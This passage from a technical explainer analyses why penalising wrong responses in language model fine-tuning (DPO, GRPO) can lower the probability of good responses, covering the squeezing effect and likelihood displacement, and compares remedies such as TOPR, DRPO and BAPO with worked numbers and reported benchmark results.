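so a response gains only if its probability is above the threshold $s$. Here $s$ is 0.56, which is below C's probability and above A's. When the model still gave B 60% of the time, $s$ was −0.16, and the same penalty would have raised both of the others, taking A from 20% to 27%.

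The old data also contains copies of A, and reinforcing them makes up for this loss on average, so A's logit still rose in the full naive update. A batch with few correct responses provides much less reinforcement to offset the penalties.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that a penalty lowers the probability of the penalised output and raises that of whichever other output was most likely before the step. The most likely other response always gains probability because $s$ in the formula above can never exceed that response's probability.

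Squeezing is usually stronger when the model is confident and when the penalised output is already rare. Both conditions are common in language models. If one next token has a probability of 90% and thousands of others share the rest, $s$ is about 0.81. Penalising one of the rare tokens then lowers the probability of all the other rare tokens too, including any good alternatives.

This effect does not depend on the reward of the most likely response. If A and C swapped probabilities, the same penalty on B would raise the correct answer's probability from 70% to 78%. Squeezing makes the most likely response even more likely, which helps on prompts the model usually gets right and hurts on the others.

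A single copy of B has this effect whichever policy produced it. But on-policy data rarely contains B, and the many penalties on C in that data far outweigh the squeeze towards C. The old data is mostly copies of B, so reusing it repeats the squeeze.

### Shared weights

So far, each response has had its own logit. In a real model, all texts depend on the same weights, which gives a penalty a second way to lower good responses. Ren and Sutherland approximate the effect of training on one text, $u$, on the log-probabilities at another text, $o$, as a product of three terms:

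$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid o) \approx -\eta\; A(o)\; K(o,u)\; G(u)$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $u$. $K$ measures how strongly a weight change that moves the logits at $u$ also moves the logits at $o$. $A$ converts the logit changes at $o$ into changes in log-probability. When $K$ is large, the model treats the two texts as similar, and penalizing one also lowers the probability of the other.

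Suppose a wrong solution and a correct one set up the same equation in slightly different words, but the wrong one later contains an arithmetic error. Penalising the whole wrong solution also lowers the probability of the set-up in the correct one. Unlike squeezing, this can happen even when the penalised response is not rare.

### DPO and fixed preference data

Researchers have studied both effects most closely in training on fixed preference data. Each example contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, minimises

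$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before DPO, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The *margin* $m$ measures how much further the model has moved towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. For each pair, a training step follows

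$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

which reinforces the preferred response and penalises the rejected one with equal weight. The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ shrinks as the margin grows, so DPO's penalties do fade, unlike those of the naive update. But they fade because the pair is well separated, however rare or common the rejected response has become. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, argues that this fading is often too weak when the rejected response is an "easy negative", and that squeezing results.

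The rejected responses are often off-policy because other models or people wrote them. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 judged the answers, as *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes. The ratios in the DPO formula resemble importance ratios but do not correct for this, because their denominator is the probability under the reference model, which did not write those responses. Even pairs that the model wrote itself become stale if training reuses them for several epochs.

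DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 nats and that of the rejected response by 50. The margin rises from 0 to 4 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely.

*ACPO* (2026) shows how little can be learned from the margin in practice. It tracked the two *implicit rewards* whose difference is the margin while training a vision-language model. Under DPO, the preferred response's implicit reward rose at first and then fell back to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. The preferred response was therefore still more likely than under the reference model, but it had lost part of its earlier gain. Two other methods and ACPO's own reached almost the same margin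 of about 27, but ACPO's had a much higher reward for the preferred response. On text-only models, *DPO-Shift* found that DPO made both preferred and rejected responses much less likely, including on test data.

### Where the probability went

To find out where the removed probability goes, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and, separately, on 5,000 from UltraFeedback, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected response, rephrasings of each, and unrelated text.

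Nearly all of these fell, after at most a brief rise. Rephrasings of the rejected responses fell faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, although the training data contained neither. Shared weights would produce this effect. The main exception was the text formed from the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. In the main experiment, its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than the preferred response rises in ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why such models sometimes repeat phrases.

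Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to make the rejected responses more likely before penalising them. They fine-tuned one model on both responses in each pair and another on only the preferred ones, then ran the same DPO on both. Before DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the first model's answers to the second's 47% of the time. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time. This supports the view that penalising unlikely responses causes the damage, but it is only indirect evidence about off-policy data because they did not track these probabilities under on-policy DPO.

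### Likelihood displacement

By 2024, several groups had reported that preferred responses lose probability during DPO. They blamed limited model capacity, the number of examples or tokens, or earlier fine-tuning. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect *likelihood displacement* and showed that it could occur without any of these factors. They trained each model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten such prompts.

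| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes and Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No and Never, and variants of Sure |

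Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when probability moves to equally good responses, as in the third row, and *catastrophic* when it moves to much worse ones.

Squeezing cannot explain these results. For two single tokens after the same prompt, the reinforcement and the penalty have opposite effects on every other logit, and these cancel exactly. The preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls, and no other logit moves. If the logits could move independently, the preferred token would therefore always gain. (In longer responses, the cancellation ends where the two texts diverge, and from there the penalty can squeeze.)

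The cause has to be in the shared weights. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding*, and computes each token's logit by comparing it with a fixed-length list for that token. Suppose one number in the hidden embedding tracks agreement, and the lists for Yes, No and Never have values of +1, −1 and −2 in that position. To make the model prefer No over Never, training can raise that number by 1, which lowers No's logit by 1 and Never's by 2 but raises Yes's by 1. If No started at 85%, Yes at 10% and Never at 5%, they end at about 53%, 46% and 1%, so the model has learned the preference but is also far more likely to say Yes.

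For whole responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). With $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response, it is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained separately on groups of 512 from five points in the ranking. The groups with higher scores lost more probability on their preferred responses, in exactly the predicted order, while those with low scores gained. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier explanation, did not predict the losses.

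### When training to refuse made models comply

The best-known result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferable, and ran DPO on the pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates fell similarly on test prompts.

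For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The rejected refusal resembled the preferred one, so penalizing it reduced refusals in general. Razin and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained only on pairs of compliant responses.

The displacement and loss of refusals occurred even though the models wrote their own response pairs, which were on-policy when training began and became stale only as it went on. Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models, and this more off-policy data caused neither problem. A clear difference between the two responses in a pair mattered more than which model wrote them.

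Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term, which directly reinforces the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. These are 2024 results on small models trained only to refuse, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen in a current model trained on a broad mix of data. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following.

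### Later replies and remedies

Later work agrees that similarity matters but differs on how to measure it and how many similar pairs it takes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several groups that blame similar pairs, each using its own measure of similarity. It also cites four papers reporting that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

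*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. When many pairs were trained together, each pair also changed the probabilities of responses in related pairs, which could make preferred responses less likely. This is consistent with the single-prompt results, which came from training for longer on pairs of short, similar answers.

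*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that the SFT term largely suppressed the decline in the probability of preferred responses. *DPO-Shift* changes the balance between preferred and rejected responses, but in the *ACPO* comparison it only partly stopped the decline, and its gain was about half that of *ACPO*'s own method.

DPO is derived using a KL penalty that keeps the model near the reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces this penalty with a different function of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It proves that to resist displacement, the function must have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or higher, but not that this is sufficient. Its method, SquaredPO, performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks, with less displacement.

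Preventing displacement may not make the model better overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### The lazy form in GRPO

GRPO uses fresh responses, so experiments with it can show whether displacement depends on old data. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each of a set of mathematics problems and kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect responses. For each problem, they made one GRPO update from the original weights and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. They did this with three models, each with either 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters.

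Many correct responses barely gained probability, and some lost it, most often in the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Deng and colleagues call this *lazy likelihood displacement*. When they removed the penalties and kept only the reinforcement, many of these gains became several times larger, so the penalties were responsible.

Each of these updates used new samples, so the updates were exactly on-policy and every importance ratio was 1. Importance weights therefore could not have helped. The finding is compatible with an accurate update, because accuracy concerns the expected reward over all responses. A step can raise the total probability of a correct response and still lower the probability of some correct responses in the sample.

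The smallest gains occurred when an incorrect response was nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. One problem asked how many primes below 30 are odd. The incorrect response listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the odd ones, so it answered eight instead of nine. The penalty applied to the whole response, including words such as "prime" and "intersection" that the correct responses also needed.

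The penalties were still useful overall. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training without them scored 39.8% over five benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead weakened the penalty on the tokens that their theory identified as most harmful to the correct responses:

| Model | GRPO | With weaker penalties on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 |
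| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

All four models improved by small margins. The largest gain comes almost entirely from one benchmark, where the score rose from 35.0 to 47.5. There is stronger evidence for the change in the correct responses' probabilities than for the benefit of this remedy.

### Collapse in search agents

In agents that use tools, the same effect may be serious enough to end training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO collapsed on all four models within 300 steps, and on the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model at around step 200.

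The probability of correct responses started falling well before the reward did. It stayed roughly flat early in training, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply and the gradients grew. When Deng and colleagues applied a single update on individual questions at steps 120 to 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of them.

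Failed attempts increasingly began with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect responses had a first search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalises every token the model wrote in a failed response, so it also penalised those good searches. The search results make matters worse, because the model assigns lower probability to its own text after reading passages it did not write. (The passages do not themselves make the data off-policy, since the model still samples its own text after them.)

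These runs were close to on-policy. Each batch of 512 was split into two updates, so responses were at most one update old when they reached the trainer. But vLLM generated the responses, and Deng and colleagues did not test an engine whose probabilities matched the trainer's. Liu and colleagues blamed engine mismatch for similar failures. Deng and colleagues argue that mismatch does not explain why PPO is more stable on such tasks. Their objection is reasonable, but mismatch may still have contributed.

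Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when training lowers the total probability of a search or answer in a response with zero or positive advantage. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model collapsed later, at about step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 it trained stably past step 500. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 33.6% with GRPO to 44.1% with LLDS, and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. The GRPO figures are the best published scores from before the collapse, so the gain does not come simply from comparing LLDS with a collapsed model.

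Protecting these probabilities prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that their decline contributed to it. This doesn't prove that the decline was the original cause, because LLDS also limits how far each update can move the policy, and that could stabilise training whatever started the problem.

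## Reducing the penalty as a response becomes unlikely

Penalizing a response that the model rarely gives does little to improve the model, but it can still take probability away from good responses. Several methods therefore shrink the penalty as the response's probability falls. They differ mainly in how gradually they reduce the penalty and in what the trainer has to measure.

### TOPR

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method of Le Roux and colleagues, treats rewards and penalties differently. A rewarded response keeps its full weight however unlikely it has become, as in the naive update. A penalised response gets its importance ratio, truncated at 1:

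$$\sum_{y:\,R\ge 0}\mu(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;+\;\sum_{y:\,R<0}\mu(y)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The ratio covers the whole response, so the trainer needs the probability of every token under both policies. The standard form has no settings to tune.

In the three-response example, TOPR gives A and C a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.0167. The expected gradients on the logits are +0.203 for A, −0.010 for B and −0.193 for C. On-policy they are +0.412, −0.006 and −0.406, so TOPR points in almost exactly the right direction at about half the size, whereas the naive update raised C's logit. (The match is this close because B hardly matters any more, which leaves only A and C to exchange probability.)

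TOPR belongs to a family of methods that Le Roux and colleagues describe by the lowest and highest weight each one allows:

| Method | Weight on rewarded responses | Weight on penalised responses |
|---|---|---|
| Positives only | 1 | 0 |
| Naive REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance weights | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ |
| Truncated importance weights | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0 to 1 |

Importance weights reinforce good responses very slowly once those responses have become unlikely. TOPR solves this problem by giving rewarded responses full weight. But the full weight also makes TOPR inaccurate in the sense used here, because it reinforces rewarded responses as often as the old policy produced them.

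The ratio can be enormous for a penalised response that π has come to favour, so the upper limit of 1 keeps any single response from dominating a batch. The limit also means that TOPR gives too little weight to wrong answers that have become more common. For example, C should have a weight of 3.5 but gets 1.

### Why the lower limit has to be zero

Le Roux and colleagues prove that setting any minimum above zero for the weight on penalties makes the objective unbounded again. This includes a small minimum, such as 0.1, meant to ensure that the model never entirely stops learning from a failure.

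The reason is that the weight stops changing once the ratio falls below the minimum $a$. From there on, the penalty is the naive penalty multiplied by $a$, and it climbs the same kind of objective:

$$a\,\mu(y)\,|R(y)|\,\big(-\log\pi(y)\big)$$

This has no upper limit as $\pi(y)$ approaches zero. With a minimum of 0.1, each tenfold cut in B's probability adds 0.138 to the objective, instead of the 1.38 it adds in the naive update, and there is always another tenfold cut to make. With a minimum of zero, a penalised response whose ratio is below 1 contributes

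$$\mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y) = \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

B's contribution to the objective is negative and can rise only to zero. When B's probability is 0.01, reducing it to zero would add only 0.01 to the objective.

The earlier prompt with two responses shows the difference in speed. The old policy produced both responses equally often. The reward is −1 for the wrong response and 0 for the right one, and the step size is 0.1.

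| Fall in the wrong response's probability | Naive updates | With a minimum weight of 0.1 | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.01 | 25 | 230 | 470 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 23 | 230 | 4,500 |
| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 23 | 230 | 45,000 |

The minimum weight slows the fall by a factor of ten, but the probability still shrinks exponentially. TOPR's figures are the same as the on-policy ones because the old data contains the wrong response with frequency $\mu(y)$, and multiplying by the ratio turns this into $\pi(y)$, which is how often fresh data would contain it.

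### Tests on mathematics

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR in a fully offline setting. They used Llama 3 8B to generate 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, then trained for one pass over the roughly 120,000 solutions without collecting any more. Correct answers received a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, with no baseline or KL penalty.

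When naive REINFORCE collapsed, most of its solutions became degenerate and lacked the phrase that should introduce the final answer. PPO improved little. DPO, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, improved more than either but ended well below TOPR. Of the four methods, only TOPR substantially reduced the share of invalid solutions.

The comparison may be unfair to PPO, because Le Roux and colleagues write its clipping in terms of the probability ratio of the whole response, with a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Ordinary PPO clips the ratio of each token instead. A 500-token response falls below 0.8 once its tokens have become about 0.05% less likely on average, when the token ratios would still be almost exactly 1.

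TOPR did better than training on the correct solutions alone mostly because it left fewer problems that the model rarely or never solved. Le Roux and colleagues found similar results on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, where TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy using 32 solutions per training problem. These results are good evidence that the failed solutions contained useful information, even though TOPR reduces the penalty on them as they become unlikely. Much of the benefit probably came early in training, while those solutions were still likely.

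TOPR also worked with data made up mostly of failures. In one test with repeated rounds of sampling and training, Le Roux and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of each batch with incorrect ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled solutions uniformly. The same selection helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were too scarce to discard.

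Another experiment used TOPR to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether solutions to MATH problems were correct. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of judgements that a program could not read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Using those judgements to weight a vote over 32 solutions raised the vote's accuracy from 56.7% to 61.5%. The comparison is with the untrained model, so it shows that TOPR works on a second task but not that it outperforms other methods there.

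### Plain importance weights did as well at first

Le Roux and colleagues also tried replacing TOPR's weights with ordinary whole-response importance weights, untruncated and applied to both rewards and penalties. Such weights should be far too noisy for text, but the model performed just as well on GSM8K, which weakens the case for TOPR's weights.

The gradients kept growing during training, but three features of the set-up limited the harm. The trainer used *gradient clipping*, which shrinks the whole update whenever its length exceeds a limit (and is unrelated to clipping the importance ratio). Only about a third of the solutions were incorrect. The solutions were also no longer than 512 tokens, so each weight was a product of fewer factors.

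Le Roux and colleagues then raised the limit on the gradient from 1 to 100 and the share of incorrect solutions to 60%. TOPR did less well than before but still improved on the original model. Ordinary importance weights made the model worse, and by the end of training 31% of its solutions counted as bad reasoning, up from 12% for the original model.

So truncation is a safeguard that an ordinary run on short responses may never need. The test combined the two changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

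In another comparison, Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR, which gives rewarded responses full weight, against a method that truncates the importance weights of both rewarded and penalized responses to between 0 and 1. The methods differed only in how they treated rewarded responses. When correct solutions had little influence in the data, the penalties made even correct solutions less likely, and only TOPR recovered. When correct solutions had more influence, the two methods performed almost identically, though the method that truncated both weights reached a slightly higher best score. Giving rewarded responses full weight therefore seems to make training more robust without improving the best score.

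### What happens with long responses

TOPR's main weakness is likely to be length, because its ratio is a product over all tokens. Suppose the log-ratios of tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier calculation of effective sample size. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the whole response's log-ratio, the average truncated weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\min(1,w)\big] = 2\,\Phi(-s/2), \qquad s = 0.05\sqrt{T}$$

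where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 58% for 500 tokens, 26% for 2,000 and about 1% for 10,000. In long reasoning, then, nearly all penalties would disappear after a small change in the policy, and TOPR would behave much like training on positives only. None of the GSM8K or MATH runs tested this, since the responses were so short.

The whole-response ratio has the advantage of reducing the penalty on tokens that follow an unlikely one, while token ratios leave the full penalty on them. In the earlier example of a 200-token response with one very unlikely token, TOPR would multiply the penalty on all 200 tokens by 0.00001. But this would also reduce the penalty on the first 49 tokens, which could have kept theirs because the model still writes them.

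### The exponential taper of DRPO

TOPR cannot be used when nobody recorded μ's probabilities. Huo and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the current policy. Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO) leaves rewards alone and multiplies each penalty by

$$\omega = \exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{D-\tau}{c}\Big)\right), \qquad D = -\log\pi(y)$$

$D$ is the response's surprisal, which their analysis of repeated penalties uses as the measure of distance. The penalty starts to fade when $D$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$; $c$ is a scale and $\lambda$ is a decay rate. Only the ratio $\lambda/c$ matters, so there are two settings to choose, $\tau$ and $\lambda/c$. The trainer recalculates the weight before each update and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

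For a softmax policy the same rule is a power of the response's probability:

$$\omega = \min\!\Big(1,\;\big(e^{\tau}\pi(y)\big)^{\lambda/c}\Big)$$

This weight equals TOPR's when $\lambda/c = 1$ and $\tau$ is the response's surprisal under μ. DRPO replaces TOPR's threshold, which depends on the old policy, with one that the developer chooses.

Huo and colleagues prove that the probability of a repeatedly penalised response then falls as a power of the number of updates $t$, as $t^{-c/\lambda}$, instead of exponentially. In the two-response example with $\tau = 2$ and $\lambda/c = 1$, the three tenfold falls in probability take about 130, 1,200 and 12,000 updates. DRPO therefore slows down like TOPR but pushes the response down almost four times as hard.

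For a Gaussian policy, how fast the weight falls also matters. The squared gradient, which determines how much each reuse adds to $D$, grows in proportion to $D$. A weight of $1/D$ cancels that growth, so each reuse still adds a constant amount to $D$. With the exponential taper, the added amount shrinks toward zero and $D$ grows only logarithmically.

Because DRPO's threshold is chosen without reference to μ, the penalty can be too small or too large. Suppose μ and π both give a wrong response with probability 0.001. The ratio is 1, so an accurate update would apply the full penalty, but DRPO with the settings above reduces it to 0.7% of its size. If μ instead gave the response with probability 0.9 and π gives it with probability 0.14, an accurate update would reduce the penalty to 16% of its size, but DRPO would apply it in full because the surprisal is still below 2.

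Long responses are also a problem because they all have a very high total surprisal. Huo and colleagues therefore use the mean surprisal per token in their language model experiments. One extremely unlikely token hardly changes this mean. In a 200-token response, making one token 100,000 times less likely raises the mean by only 0.06 nats, and with $\lambda/c = 1$ the penalty shrinks by at most 6%.

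### Tests of the taper

Huo and colleagues also isolated the effect of distance in the simulated task where removing or capping distant penalties prevented collapse. They gave all penalised actions the same reward but placed them at different distances from the policy, and the more distant actions produced larger updates.

The total strength of the penalties matters along with their distance, which complicates the case for a taper. Multiplying all penalties by the same small constant also prevented collapse. When Huo and colleagues removed the distant penalties but strengthened the nearby ones to compensate, the policy recovered only partly. However, a constant multiplier has to be small enough for the particular balance of rewards and penalties, while a taper that fades quickly enough doesn't need this adjustment.

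They also compared the exponential taper with slower ones, setting each to keep either the same total penalty or the same penalty near the policy. The exponential taper kept more of the nearby penalty for a given amount of distant penalty. This follows almost directly from its shape, so the comparison mostly confirms that the taper behaves as designed rather than testing whether the design is useful.

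The language model test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Huo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions. The comparison included AsymRE, which weakens penalties by changing the baseline.

| Method | Success with the most likely tokens | Success in at least one of eight attempts | Valid expressions |
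|---|---|---|---|
| AsymRE | 6.80% | 14.38% | 99.48% |
| A variant of TOPR | 7.53% | 14.41% | 99.14% |
| DPO | 2.32% | 8.48% | 66.24% |
| DRPO | 7.62% | 15.72% | 99.40% |

In a separate search over settings with two random seeds, the best result over eight attempts was 15.7% for the exponential taper, 14.5% and 13.6% for two slower tapers, 14.2% for a constant multiplier, and 14.0% for positives only.

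These differences are small and come from one task with a very small model, and the scores were measured on the same validation puzzles used to choose the settings. The TOPR variant fits its own reference policy instead of using the recorded μ, so the table is weak evidence about the original method. The clearest result is that DPO lost its ability to write valid expressions when fixed data was heavily reused, while the other three methods kept it.

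Huo and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that one cannot tell from a response's distance from the policy whether penalising it would still help. Some penalties on rare responses are obsolete, while others still push the policy in a useful direction, and the taper weakens both.

### Adjusting the clipping range to the batch

TOPR and DRPO treat each response separately, while *BAPO* starts from the balance between rewarded and penalised tokens in the whole batch. In its GRPO runs, rewarded tokens were a minority and contributed less than half of the loss. This was partly because the model failed more often early in training, and partly because it wrote longer responses to hard problems, so failures on them added more penalised tokens.

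Its second argument concerns *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y_t),\;\hat A_t X_t\big)$$

where $X_t$ is 1 if clipping leaves the token's gradient in place and 0 if it removes it. Penalising an unlikely token pairs a low log-probability with a negative advantage, which makes the covariance positive and the entropy fall. Reinforcing an unlikely token has the opposite effect. A fixed clipping range removes many of those reinforcements, so the policy becomes steadily less varied. This fits with the squeezing effect, in which a penalty on a rare token concentrates probability on the most likely one.

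BAPO (Balanced Policy Optimization with Adaptive Clipping) therefore chooses a new clipping range for every update:

1. It starts with a lower limit of 0.6 and an upper limit of 1.2.
2. It calculates how much of the loss comes from rewarded tokens.
3. If this is below a target of 0.4, it raises the limits in small steps, by 0.05 for the upper and 0.02 for the lower. A higher upper limit lets in more reinforcement, and a higher lower limit removes more penalties.
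4. It stops when the batch reaches the target or the lower limit reaches about 0.9. The upper limit can go no higher than 3.

As printed, the formula divides the loss from rewarded tokens by the absolute value of the net loss, in which rewards and penalties partly cancel. On that reading, a batch dominated by penalties meets the target when rewarded tokens supply about 22% of the total size of the two losses, added without cancelling. Anyone implementing the rule should therefore check whether the code uses the printed formula.

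BAPO sometimes keeps penalties that GRPO would drop. Its lower limit on the ratio starts at 0.6, below the usual 0.8, and rises only when rewards are too weak. A penalised token with a ratio of 0.7 can therefore keep its penalty in one batch and lose it in the next. BAPO also relies on token ratios, which don't reflect whether the model still writes the text before a token.

The main comparison used two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and responses of up to 64,000 tokens. The scores are averages over 16 attempts at each problem in the AIME mathematics competition:

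| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B before reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 59.0 |
| 7B with GRPO | 69.2 | 59.2 |
| 7B with BAPO | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| 32B before reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 78.1 |
| 32B with GRPO | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| 32B with BAPO | 87.1 | 80.0 |

BAPO scored 1.2 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO in all four comparisons. Each year's benchmark has 30 problems, so the largest of these gains amounts to about one problem. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a larger difference on MATH, with 66.0% accuracy using BAPO and 58.4% using GRPO.

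The tests more relevant to stale data varied the number of updates per batch on a 7-billion-parameter model. At every staleness tested, BAPO outperformed both GRPO with its usual range and GRPO with only the upper limit raised. It was also more stable when the system paused long responses and finished them with newer weights. These results support adjusting both limits, but they don't separate the effect of removing penalties from that of admitting more reinforcement.

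### Dropping whole responses

The masking rule in *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a fixed threshold $\delta$ and makes one decision for the whole response. The trainer multiplies the response's contribution by

$$M(y) = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A < 0 \text{ and } d(y) > \delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $d(y)$ is the KL divergence between μ and π, measured on that response. The reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas a failure it would no longer produce can mislead it.

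The rule takes μ's probabilities directly from the generation engine, so the measured divergence includes both the mismatch between the generation and training engines and the staleness that builds up when the trainer splits a large batch into several updates. Recomputing the probabilities in the training engine would leave out the mismatch.

A mask like this is easy to add to GRPO, and it removes the penalty on tokens after an unlikely one, which clipping leaves in place. Its weakness is that a response even slightly over the threshold $\delta$ loses all of its remaining penalty at once, so the result depends on a good choice of $\delta$. In tests of the μ-GRPO veto, which also drops whole responses, a threshold that was too strict lowered accuracy by almost three points.

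### The rules applied to one response

Response B had a probability of 0.6 under μ and has 0.01 under π, a ratio of 0.0167. Each rule gives its penalty a different weight:

| Rule | Weight on B's penalty | What the trainer needs | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive update | 1 | Nothing extra | None |
| DRPO | 0.07 | π's probability | Threshold 2, scale 1, decay rate 1 |
| TOPR | 0.0167 | Both probabilities for the whole response | None |
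| PPO or GRPO clipping | 0 | Both probabilities for each token | Lower limit 0.8 |
| BAPO | 0 | Both probabilities for each token, and the balance of the batch | Lower limit between 0.6 and 0.9 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*'s mask | 0 if δ is below 4.1 nats | Both probabilities for each token | δ |
| Positives only | 0 | The sign of the reward | None |

B is a single choice here, so ordinary clipping removes its penalty and the mask would have no further effect. If B were one token among hundreds in a longer response, only the rules based on the whole response would reduce the penalty on the tokens after it.

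With these weights, the correct answer, A, loses much less probability. In the earlier step of size 1, one naive penalty on B reduced A's probability from 29% to 21.5%. With DRPO's weight, it falls to 28.4%, and with TOPR's, to 28.9%.

### Choosing a rule

The choice of method depends first on whether μ's probabilities are available. Without them, the options in the table are DRPO's taper and training only on positives. The taper keeps some of the information in the failures, but its threshold needs tuning, and there is little evidence for it in language models.

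If the probabilities are available and the responses are no longer than a few hundred tokens, TOPR is a good default. It has nothing to tune, and on two sets of problems it performed better than training on positive responses alone. Its penalties also fade at the on-policy rate as a response becomes unlikely.

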